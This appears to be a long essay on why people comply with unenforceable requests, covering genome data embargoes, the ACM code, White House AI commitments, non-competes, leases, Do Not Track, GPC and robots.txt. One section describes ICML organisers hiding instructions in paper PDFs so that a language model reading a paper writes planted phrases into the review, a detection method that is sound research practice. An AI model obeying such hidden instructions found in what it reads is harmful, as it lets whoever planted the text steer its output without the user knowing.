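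*Unpublished genomic data* (Nanda and Kowalczuk, 2014), written by two employees of the publisher BioMed Central, gives the best account of a breach. One of the publisher's journals, *BMC Genomics*, had published a comparison of 103 fungal genomes. Some of the genomes turned out to be unpublished, and the comparison's authors hadn't told the people who produced them about the study. Only two were under an explicit embargo. After talks with the producers, the authors issued a correction that removed those two and seven other unpublished genomes from the analysis.

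The authors gave up more than the embargo required, without a lawsuit or a retraction. The publisher also added a section to its editorial policies stating that it expects authors to contact the owners of unpublished genomes before starting their research. A journal can do this because authors need it to publish their work, whereas the creators of Tiny Images had no such leverage over the people who kept copies.

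Nanda and Kowalczuk write that the process usually works well and that referees have usually been the ones to spot problems. Their opinion is informed, because they see disputes, but it isn't a compliance rate. When a referee catches a breach and the authors fix it before publication, readers don't learn of it, so the public record understates both how often people broke the norm and how often colleagues enforced it.

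The effect of the norm is even less certain than the compliance rate. Amann, Baichoo and colleagues point out in *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* that outsiders may once have been unable to publish before the producers even when they got the data immediately. If outsiders needed 18 months for an analysis that the producers could finish in 12, the producers would have published first without any agreement. Complying with the request meant giving up the chance to publish first only after outsiders acquired better tools.

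### Why the field could keep the bargain, and why it came under strain

Nanda and Kowalczuk observe that genome researchers who use other people's data may later produce data themselves. A researcher who scooped a colleague could expect to be scooped in turn. The large projects also depended on a few funders, and the referees for a genome paper were likely to know whose data it used.

Users also had a selfish reason to want the norm to survive. "I think you must have a compromise," Contreras said in WashU's *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields* (2010), because otherwise these shared bodies of data wouldn't exist. But that reason is weak for any one user. Someone who scoops a colleague gets all the credit for the paper, while the whole field suffers if producers become more secretive. The norm therefore needed people who would notice violations and object to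 them.

Breaches became harder to notice as the field grew. Amann and colleagues describe public databases holding hundreds of thousands of datasets, with no comprehensive automatic way to tell which ones their producers had already published. A single study might use thousands of them. Nanda and Kowalczuk had already warned that referees and editors couldn't know the conditions of use for every genome.

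Amann and colleagues also object to the norm itself. They call the Fort Lauderdale text self-contradictory because it combines a call for producers to release data "without restriction" with a recommendation that users show restraint. They want anyone to be free to publish on public genome data, except sensitive human data, and want universities and funders to reward producers in other ways. ENCODE has dropped its nine-month delay.

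The norm still exists. *High-coverage genomes to elucidate the evolution of penguins* released 19 genomes early and asked others planning similar comparisons to follow the Fort Lauderdale and Toronto rules. The Vertebrate Genomes Project's embargo lasts up to a year and exempts studies of up to five genes or gene families within a species.

Other projects withheld their data for a time rather than rely on users' restraint. MalariaGEN, which studies malaria largely in Africa, held back each dataset for nine months so that researchers in richer countries couldn't scoop the local teams. As Joly and colleagues note, users can't breach a publication delay if they don't have the data. The US National Institutes of Health adopted a similar policy in 2014, which keeps large sets of human genomic data closed for up to six months. Such a delay protects producers from both careless and unscrupulous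 users, but it also keeps everyone else from starting work on the data.

### Does reading a code of ethics change what developers decide?

Genome researchers had colleagues watching them, but a code of conduct might also work when nobody is watching, by reminding people of duties they would otherwise overlook. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

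The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

All the participants then considered the same 11 dilemmas, based on programmers' forum posts and an earlier study of business students. The topics included collecting user data, honesty to customers and writing software that cheats on a test, as Volkswagen's did on emissions tests. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

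The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code.

This result counts against a large effect, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected. With about 50 professionals in each group, the code would have had to shift the answers to an evenly split question by roughly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The biggest gap was 21 points, on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who saw the code picked the first option, against 50% of the others. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, so one gap of that size could well be due to chance.

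The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a detailed code to a general reminder about ethics. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of giving the code to people who had no reminder. Many participants may also have already known the code's main points.

A hypothetical choice is also a poor substitute for a real one, because someone filling in a questionnaire can tick the honest answer without consequence and has no manager waiting for the software. A code might have even less effect at work, where people forget it, or it might have more, because an employee can cite it when refusing an order. McNamara and colleagues chose hypothetical cases partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions.

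Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people who had a code of conduct made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no significant effect.

A well-known scandal may be more memorable than a code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more cautious.

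### AI use that nobody can see

For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. It based the rule on its code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions to their work.

Authors can easily break a disclosure rule without being noticed. ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, and noted that careless use often leads to false claims and invented references. Editors can spot an invented reference, but an author who checks the references and rewrites the prose may leave no sign of AI use.

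Journals with disclosure rules have the same difficulty. Suppose five papers in 100 disclose AI use. If only those five authors used AI, compliance is perfect, but if 50 did, only a tenth complied. The journal needs an independent estimate of how many authors used AI, but software that guesses from writing style can mistake human writing for AI output.

In 2026, another machine learning conference, ICML, found a way to catch some hidden AI use. ICML's *LLM Policy* gave reviewers two sets of rules, partly to respect authors who didn't want anyone to feed their papers to a language model. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers put reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either.

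*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. A human reader wouldn't see it, but a language model given the file would be instructed to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

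One conference caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to, in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected the 497 papers involved.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but this figure understates the violation rate. The total includes reviews under Policy B, written by reviewers who hadn't agreed to the ban. The trap also worked mainly on people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review. Even then, some models didn't follow the instruction, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. If half of all reviews fell under the ban and the trap exposed one violation in five, the true rate would be about 10%.

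The trap caught 506 reviewers using a model despite the ban, but it caught only 51 of them doing so in more than half of their reviews. The others may have kept their word until they ran short of time or met a paper they didn't understand, though some may just have hidden their other uses better.

ICML did police this rule, and its *Peer-review Ethics* warned reviewers that breaking it could get their own papers rejected. The case is still useful evidence about unpoliced rules, because many of those caught presumably thought nobody could check. It doesn't show how much the ban achieved, because that would require knowing how often similar reviewers paste in a model's answers when they haven't agreed to a ban, and the reviewers who insisted on Policy B aren't similar.

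### Promises to the White House

ICML's reviewers had made a promise rather than just received a request. People who promise have seen the terms and chosen to accept them, while someone who downloads a dataset may never read its creator's wishes. People are also more likely to make promises they find easy to keep. So a group that has promised should comply more than one that was only asked, even if promising changes nobody's behaviour. Experiments on pledges and oaths can test whether it does.

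Starting in 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

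The companies were best at keeping promises they had other reasons to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. All except Apple stated what people shouldn't use their models for, so the promise to publish a usage request was among the easiest to keep.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, but a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories also do little model development. The low average therefore can't show that companies neglect promises when nobody checks, because a company that kept this promise without disclosing it would also have scored zero.

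Vague wording made scoring even harder. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what would count. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on only about 76% of the judgements.

The scores are weak evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment led them to act differently.

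### Visibility, size and cost

| Case | Community | Who could notice a breach | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome data | A small field that grew | Producers, referees and editors | Delaying a paper, often by nine to 12 months |
| ACM code | All software developers | Sometimes colleagues or users | Nothing in a questionnaire, perhaps a job in real life |
| ICML's ban on AI | Reviewers for about 25,000 papers | Normally nobody | Doing all the work of a review unaided |
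| White House commitments | 16 companies | Often only company staff | Little for describing a model, much more for securing its weights |

Visible conduct probably matters more than a small community, which helps mainly when its members can see one another's work. The White House commitments involved only 16 companies, all under close public attention, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether most of them had kept their promises. There were far more genome researchers, but they could settle the fungal case because the paper showed which genomes its authors had used.

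Complying can also become harder after someone has agreed to it. Reviewers who accepted ICML's ban chose it, or at least didn't mind it, before they had papers to read and a deadline to meet. In genomics, what people gave up by complying depended partly on what other users did. A researcher who waited nine months for the producers to publish could lose the result to another team that hadn't waited, and that risk grew as more teams became able to do the analysis.

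## Why do some people comply when nothing forces them to?

Some people comply with an unenforceable request because they think it is enforceable. Others comply because they feel they ought to, have given their word, have a reputation to protect, or lose almost nothing by complying. The first three explanations have the best experimental support, but in nearly all the experiments people had signed a contract or were dealing with a partner, which is usually not true of someone who downloads a dataset or a model anonymously.

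### Mistaking a void term for a binding one

Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. Some US states, including California, don't enforce them. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to find out whether the clauses affect behavior anyway. Workers with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and tended to avoid competitors when they did move, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Even where courts wouldn't enforce the clause, workers often named it as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer. In an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), the same researchers estimated that the clause was a factor in declining about 40% of competitors' offers.

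A survey can't show what these workers would have done without the clause. Employers choose which workers to bind, so those workers may differ from others in ways that affect whether they change jobs. Some may also cite the non-compete as a polite reason for turning down a job they didn't much want.

Many of the workers do seem to be mistaken about the law, though. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-competes, including their own, are enforceable. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes thought they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that don't. These figures are so close that most people can't be reasoning from their own state's law, and they probably assume that whatever is in a contract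 is binding.

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested this assumption on tenants. She asked 397 people in Massachusetts to read and sign a lease, then imagine that rain had come through a roof the landlord had failed to fix and ruined their television. Under state law the landlord has to pay, and any lease term to the contrary is void. One version of the lease contained such a void term, one correctly stated that the landlord was liable, and one didn't mention the subject. Of those who read the void term, 23% said they would pay for the repair themselves without contacting the landlord, compared with 16% of those whose lease didn't mention liability and 2% of those whose lease stated it correctly.

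Furth-Matzkin emphasises the gap between 23% and 2%, but the accurate lease told tenants about a right that many didn't know they had. The silent lease is a better baseline for measuring the effect of adding a void term, and that gap is only seven percentage points. A later experiment with 405 people found 22% and 13%, a gap of nine points. With samples this small, either gap could be due to chance. All of these figures come from answers to a hypothetical question.

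The effect on beliefs was much larger. In another experiment, 105 people were offered a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and they could look up the answer online. Of those who read the silent lease, 72% got it right, compared with 32% of those who read the void term. The void term also discouraged people from checking: 57% of those who read it searched the web, compared with 91% of those with the silent lease.

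### The non-compete that worked only after a reminder

In a field experiment reported in *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with an investment firm to make about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The job was to review eight résumés for at most an hour's pay. Some contracts, chosen at random, had a non-compete clause that barred the recruiter from working for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months. The clause was on page seven in some of these contracts, while in others it was on the first page and needed a separate signature. The firm had agreed never to enforce it, but the recruiters didn't know that.

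A few weeks later, a rival firm offered work to everyone who had done the job. At first the non-compete made no detectable difference to how many accepted, even among people who had signed it separately on page one. About four weeks after the rival's offer, the original firm sent the recruiters a message reminding them of their obligations. After that, recruiters whose original offer had included the conspicuous page-one clause were 36% less likely to work for the rival than those offered a contract without a non-compete. Recruiters offered a contract with the clause on page seven were 52% less likely.

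The researchers assigned the clauses at random, so the clauses very likely caused these differences. The reminder's importance is inferred from timing, because the researchers didn't randomly withhold it from anyone. But the inference fits the behaviour of 314 recruiters who had signed without opening page seven. Before the reminder, those with a hidden non-compete joined the rival about as often as those without one. Afterwards, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to join than those without one.

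Cowgill and colleagues found no meaningful difference between recruiters in states that enforce non-competes and those in states that don't. This again looks like mistaken belief, but the contract specified Florida law and courts, and Florida enforces non-competes, so a Californian who worried about being sued there wasn't necessarily mistaken. Some recruiters may also have complied because they felt bound by what they had signed, whether or not a court would enforce it.

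### Feeling obliged

Economists have tried to isolate that feeling in the laboratory, often with a public goods game. Each player gets some money and can keep it or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, told players they were obliged to contribute a minimum amount, and varied that amount while keeping the financial incentives the same. Changing the minimum significantly changed average contributions.

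Contributions still fell as the game went on, although the obligation affected how fast. Raising the minimum partway through revived contributions for a while, and lowering it made no difference to the decline. If usage requests work similarly, developers shouldn't count on users to keep following them years after release.

Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*, studied agreements that nothing enforced. In one of their four games, both players started with 20 units of money and chose a number from 0 to 10. Each step up cost the player two units and gave the partner six. Two selfish players would both choose 0 and keep their 20 units, while two who chose 10 would each end with 60. Before some rounds, the players could make a "handshake" agreement to choose the best action for the pair, but they could still choose any number.

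Across the four games, the handshake raised players' choices by 30% to 90%. Players were anonymous and got a new partner every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. The researchers also asked everyone which kinds of agreement they wanted and compared people with the same preferences, which rules out the possibility that only cooperative people had made handshakes.

Kessler and Leider explain the result with a simple formula. A player who falls short of the agreed action gets a satisfaction of

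*U = π − φ · g(x̂ − x)*

where *π* is the money earned, *x̂* is the agreed action and *x* is what the player actually does. The function *g* grows as the player falls further short, and *φ* is how much that player minds. Someone with a *φ* of zero ignores the agreement, and someone with a very high *φ* always keeps it.

Part of the effect came from players' expectations rather than from guilt. After a handshake, players expected their partners to be more generous, and many people are generous to those they expect to be generous in return. The researchers estimated that only 30% to 40% of the effect remained once they allowed for these expectations. A person who downloads a model has no partner making a matching sacrifice, so perhaps only that smaller part applies.

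One version of the experiment comes closer to a usage request. One player, picked at random, decided whether there would be an agreement. The other player had no say and had promised nothing, yet also chose higher numbers, by about 1.5 steps in the game described above. But the agreement covered both players, while a usage request asks something only of the user. A developer who has given away a model could still argue that they have already made the first generous move.

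### Giving one's word

In a trust game that Krupka, Leider and Jiang describe in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, most participants made promises and largely kept them even when doing so was costly.

Some people will even give up money to avoid making a promise they expect to break. In Kessler and Leider's games, between 9% and 20% of players, depending on the game, asked for the handshake much less often in the second half. This lost them money, because a handshake made their partners more generous whatever they did themselves. The researchers suspect these players had stopped intending to cooperate and didn't want to go back on their word.

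The recruiters who separately signed the non-compete on page one don't fit this pattern as easily. They had made about as clear a promise as a contract allows, yet until the reminder arrived they joined the rival as readily as people who had promised nothing. The delay may be one reason, since laboratory players choose moments after agreeing, whereas the rival's offer came on average 26 days after the recruiters had finished the job. The conspicuous clause also reduced the share who signed by 15%, and those who dropped out may have been the people who would have taken it most seriously. A developer who asks users for a promise could likewise lose the conscientious ones.

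### Having something to lose

Reputation gives people a selfish reason to comply. Suppose that someone would gain *G* by ignoring a request, that others would find out with probability *p*, and that the person would then lose goodwill worth *L*. Fear for their reputation is enough to make them comply only if *pL* is greater than *G*. *L* is largest for those who expect to deal with the same people for years, such as a company with customers or a scientist who needs referees.

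This predicts that identifiable actors will comply when others can see what they do, which fits the finding that large AI companies' crawlers mostly obey robots.txt when they run under their own names. For an anonymous downloader, *p* is close to zero, so the product is too, even if exposure would hurt them badly. Reputation can also fail to make identifiable people comply. They can reduce *p* by hiding what they do, and *L* may be tiny if nobody minds, as when referees accepted papers that openly used the withdrawn DukeMTMC data.

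The evidence for reputation in these cases comes mostly from comparing who complies with who doesn't, which is weaker than an experiment. Large companies also have lawyers, written policies and engineers with time to read a standard, and any of these could produce the same pattern. Reputation also can't be the whole explanation, because *Honesty and Informal Agreements* points out that people keep their word in experiments even when they are anonymous and will never meet again.

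### Requests that ask for little

If people weigh their discomfort at ignoring a request against what they would gain, then even those who care only slightly should comply when they would give up almost nothing. The recruiters' behavior offers some support for this. All of their contracts, with or without a non-compete, forbade sharing the first firm's confidential material, including the résumés. The rival wanted candidates for a similar job, so a recruiter could have saved effort by passing those résumés on, but only about 4% did. Complying didn't require them to give up much, since they could look for other candidates or decline the job.

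Every contract had the confidentiality terms, and many recruiters might have kept the résumés private anyway, so we can't tell from the 4% whether the terms worked. The rival's pay is more informative, because the researchers randomly set it at either $27 or $62 an hour. Before the reminder, the higher rate raised the proportion of recruiters who shared a résumé by roughly four percentage points. Some of that increase must have come from more recruiters taking the rival's job, and so having an occasion to share, rather than from greater temptation among those who took it.

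Cowgill and colleagues also used the random pay rates to estimate the non-compete's effect in dollars. After the reminder, the conspicuous clause deterred recruiters about as much as a pay cut of $29 an hour would have, and the hidden clause about as much as a cut of $50. The rival's average offer was only $44.50 an hour. The recruiters were willing to give up a lot of money per hour, but the job was short. Someone with a year's salary or a profitable product at stake might not give up money at the same rate.

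Low cost isn't enough if people never think about the request, as the many models published without a licence text or copyright notice suggest.

### Hardly anyone reads the terms

A request can't create a mistaken belief or a sense of duty in someone who hasn't seen it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014, as reported by Furth-Matzkin) found that only one or two in every thousand retail software buyers looked at the licence agreement before buying. If users read a model's terms equally rarely, the request would change the behaviour of at most 0.2% of them, even if every reader obeyed.

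The recruiters did little better, though they work with employment contracts. Among those who opened a contract with the clause on page seven, the median time spent on that page was about two seconds, and a third skipped it. The clause did put off some of those who read it, since among recruiters who spent at least five seconds on the page, those with a non-compete there were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign than those without one.

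Most of the laboratory results therefore describe how people behave after reading the terms, which people rarely do in ordinary life. Furth-Matzkin gave her participants the lease to read, and Kessler and Leider put the agreement on the screen just before each choice.

People are more likely to read terms when they have a reason to, though. In a survey of Massachusetts tenants that Furth-Matzkin cites, 51% of those who had had a problem with their rental said they looked at the lease because of it. The recruiters also responded when the firm put the terms in front of them. A model card may have more readers than a software licence because developers open it to find out how to run the model, but they may go straight to the sample code and miss a sentence about intended use further down.

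### What carries over to an anonymous download

Reputation gives users of a released model almost no reason to comply, and promises matter only if users have to make them. Downloading an Apache-licensed model from a public page usually involves no promise about how to use it. A developer who doesn't know who has the weights also can't send them the kind of reminder that mattered so much to the recruiters.

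People should still feel some obligation to honour a usage request, since strangers who would never meet again felt obliged to keep their agreements. But each of those strangers knew that a particular person would lose money if they broke the agreement. Someone who ignores "research and educational use" may not be able to name anyone who is worse off. People may feel more obliged when the request gives a reason and identifies who could be harmed, as the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images did when they explained that their pictures carried derogatory labels. Some supporters of AI licences similarly argue that licences matter mainly because they convey norms.

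Anonymous users can still mistakenly believe that terms are binding, because that belief depends on what they think the law is, not on whether anyone knows who they are. A document that looks like a contract, with capital letters and the word "must", is more likely to create this belief than a sentence saying what a model is intended for. But an anonymous user who holds this belief may also reason, correctly, that nobody will find out if they break the terms. The recruiters and tenants, by contrast, were dealing with a firm or landlord who knew their names.

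Some people comply because they give up little by doing so, and this explanation applies fully to released software, data and AI models. But it is the least useful explanation for a developer, who presumably wants to influence people with something to gain from ignoring the request.

### When users learn the law

People who comply because of a mistaken belief may stop when someone corrects it. In her last experiment, Furth-Matzkin told some participants that the landlord had to pay and that no lease could change this. Among those who had read the void term, this information reduced the share who would pay for the repair themselves from 22% to 5%, close to the 2% and 3% for the other two leases. Real tenants would probably react less strongly, because they have to find the information, trust it and risk a quarrel with their landlord.

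Mistakes about contracts can persist for a long time. *Leases as Forms* studied about 170,000 leases from Philadelphia and found them highly likely to contain unenforceable terms. Furth-Matzkin explains that landlords have little reason to remove these terms, because a court will typically strike out the void term and leave the rest of the lease in force.

Software developers may learn that a term is unenforceable sooner than tenants do, because they discuss licences in public. Anyone who searched for advice on non-commercial datasets could find people saying that everybody assumes such licences don't apply to models. Companies with lawyers would probably learn even sooner. A request that relied on people wrongly believing it was binding would then stop restraining large commercial users first, while still restraining students and hobbyists, who are less able to do large-scale damage.

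There is also an ethical objection to relying on the mistake. A developer who presents a term as binding while knowing that it isn't gets compliance by misleading people, and the harm falls on those who believe it. Recruiters who signed the hidden non-compete earned about 6% less from the two firms on average than they would have without it. In AI, a researcher might abandon a harmless, legal project. Every US state bans deceptive practices in consumer transactions, and some of these laws cover false statements about the law itself, though it is doubtful whether they would apply to a free model.

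A developer who misleads users with an unenforceable term may be trying to prevent surveillance or harassment, which is a better motive than that of a landlord who misleads tenants for money. But people planning surveillance are among those with the most reason to check whether the term is binding. The objection to misleading users is also weaker when the developer doesn't know whether the term is enforceable and says so, as the publishers of the Hippocratic License do.

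A request can still work when it is candid about being unenforceable. Kessler and Leider's players chose more generously when they had a handshake agreement, even though they could see that it left them free to pick any number.

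## What changes when a request gains legal or technical backing?

Legal backing can turn a request that nearly everyone ignores into one that about half of the measured recipients acknowledge, though acknowledging it doesn't always change what they do. Technical backing can work without goodwill, but only against programs that a website can recognise or, for downloadable files, until somebody shares a copy.

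The best evidence on legal backing comes from two similar signals that web browsers send to websites on behalf of their users. Websites were free to ignore the first, Do Not Track, but California requires many businesses to honour the second, Global Privacy Control (GPC). Both signals carry requests from visitors to websites, the reverse of robots.txt, but comparing them still shows what a law can add.

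### Do Not Track

A browser sends a few lines of information, called headers, with every page request. *Do Not Track*, a history by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, dates the idea of using a header to refuse tracking to 2009. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010, and Safari and Firefox added it as a setting in 2011. Websites didn't change their behaviour in response. California law required them to state whether they complied with the header, but didn't require them to comply.

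In 2011, Stanford researchers tested 75 members of an advertising industry group and found ads or other tracking content on 64 of their websites. Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt-Out* reports that at least two members were taking overt steps to respect Do Not Track.

*The Web Never Forgets* (2014) measured the effect of Do Not Track by visiting the 3,000 most popular websites with the signal off and with it on. The researchers looked for cookie synchronisation, in which tracking companies share the identification numbers they have given a user. With the signal on, 2.9% fewer web domains were involved and 2.6% fewer identifiers were shared. The researchers called this negligible, and differences that small could easily arise between two visits to the same sites. Some companies may have kept collecting data but stopped using it to choose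 ads, which this test wouldn't have detected.

Yahoo and Twitter promised to respect the Do Not Track signal and later stopped, according to Gizmodo, which admitted that its own site ignored it. Google offered the setting in its Chrome browser but didn't honour it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, had formed a group in 2011 to define the signal. The technology news site LWN reports that the group closed in January 2019. In the final version of its specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the group explained that too few companies had adopted the signal to justify further work.

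### Global Privacy Control

GPC also works through a header, but it has legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives Californians the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and covered businesses must treat GPC as a valid use of that right. The Act applies to businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make at least half their revenue from selling such data.

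For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) visited 11,708 websites with GPC switched on. They couldn't see what each company did with its data, so they checked the codes that sites use to tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out. They counted a site as compliant if every such code it used changed to "opted out". For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) later ran a similar test on 7,896 popular sites from computers in California.

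| Date | Sites that opted the visitor out | Sites counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 12% | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | Hausladen and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| December 2023 | 44% | 3,226 that sold or shared data and used a code | Hausladen and colleagues |
| February 2024 | 43% | 3,402 of the same kind | Hausladen and colleagues |
| April 2024 | 45% | 3,566 of the same kind | Hausladen and colleagues |
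| August 2025 | 47% | 1,310 that used the older of two industry codes | Aziz and Wilson |

These compliance rates probably come close to measuring the effect of the GPC signal. The codes normally indicate that a visitor has not opted out, so a site that changes its code when GPC is on has almost certainly responded to the signal.

However, the rates leave out most websites, because only about a third of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues judged to be selling or sharing data used any of the codes. The others may have ignored GPC or responded in a way the test couldn't detect.

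A changed code also doesn't stop tracking by itself. Aziz and Wilson compared visits with and without an opt-out, counting tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit. Depending on the opt-out method (GPC, a consent banner or the codes themselves), 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading the pixels, 57% to 64% loaded fewer, and 29% to 38% loaded as many or more. Many of the reductions were small. Because the researchers made only one round of visits without an opt-out, they couldn't measure how much the number of pixels varies from one visit to the next. But sites that loaded fewer or none outnumbered the rest by roughly two to one, which chance alone probably wouldn't produce.

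One reason for the modest effect may be that the codes often don't reach advertisers, who then can't respond to them. In the visits without an opt-out, 82.7% of advertisers never received a code from any site. Model licences that disappear during repackaging fail to reach later users in the same way.

Some tracking after an opt-out may be legal, because a site can keep sending data to a company that works for it under a contract forbidding other uses. Such contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell which transfers break the law. That limitation also applies to an audit by webXray, a firm that sells privacy audits to businesses and to lawyers looking for violations. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that webXray found Google still tracking users in 86% of cases with GPC on, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied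 that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies are needed for operational purposes. California law doesn't ban cookies as such, so a cookie set after an opt-out may suggest a violation but doesn't prove one.

### Did the fines make a difference?

California fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. Disney later paid $2.75 million in a settlement under the same law. One study measured 12% compliance in August 2022 and another measured 44% at the end of 2023, but they covered different sites and counted compliance differently. Charatan and Birrell (2023) provide a better comparison because they followed 25,000 websites for a year. Hausladen and colleagues report that the number respecting GPC increased between November 2022 and November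 2023.

Around the time of the Sephora fine, businesses gained a small incentive to comply besides the fear of being fined. Revisions to the law that took effect in January 2023 let businesses that respected automatic opt-out signals remove the "Do Not Sell" link from their home pages.

Compliance barely moved between the end of 2023 and August 2025. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that ignored GPC (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*). Since January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm to visitors that they have honoured the signal, though Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many do so confusingly. Aziz and Wilson tested GPC a month before the investigation began, so repeating their test on the same sites would show whether compliance has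 changed since. The webXray audit came after the investigation began, but it counted cookies rather than codes.

### What else differed between the two signals

The law is only part of the reason GPC has had better results than Do Not Track. Do Not Track was a request that companies stop tracking people, and the W3C group spent years trying to settle what that required. GPC is a narrower request, since a business that honours it can still collect data for its own use.

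Complying has also become easier. Many companies now buy software to handle privacy choices on their websites, and some of it opts visitors out automatically when it detects GPC. OneTrust, the most common product, was on 17.8% of the sites that Aziz and Wilson visited. But companies bought this software largely because of privacy laws, so those laws are indirectly responsible for some of its effect.

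Do Not Track and GPC also look more different than they are because researchers measured them differently. The main Do Not Track test counted tracking activity, while most GPC studies count codes. GPC's advantage is likely smaller when researchers measure tracking.

### Is robots.txt legally binding?

In the United States, robots.txt has much the same legal status as Do Not Track had, at least under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and also alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, broke this law by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt bans.

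In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed a claim that ignoring robots.txt circumvents an access control. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a measure controls access if visitors need some information, process or treatment authorised by the copyright owner to get in. A crawler can load a page that robots.txt puts off limits without any of these. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He added that disregarding an instruction isn't circumvention, a term that covers acts more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

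Ziff Davis tried again with new allegations. It said that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on robots.txt, then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. These allegations are unproven, and Stein ruled three days later that the legal claim would fail even if they were true. Ziff Davis had also argued that all reputable companies obey the file. Stein answered that this didn't change the "precatory nature" of the requests, using a word that courts also apply to nonbinding wishes in wills.

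Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the ruling covers only one section of one statute and leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or unauthorised access to a computer. He found only 17 American cases that mention the file or similar instructions. The ruling also doesn't affect Ziff Davis's main copyright claims, so a company that can ignore robots.txt may still be liable for what it copies.

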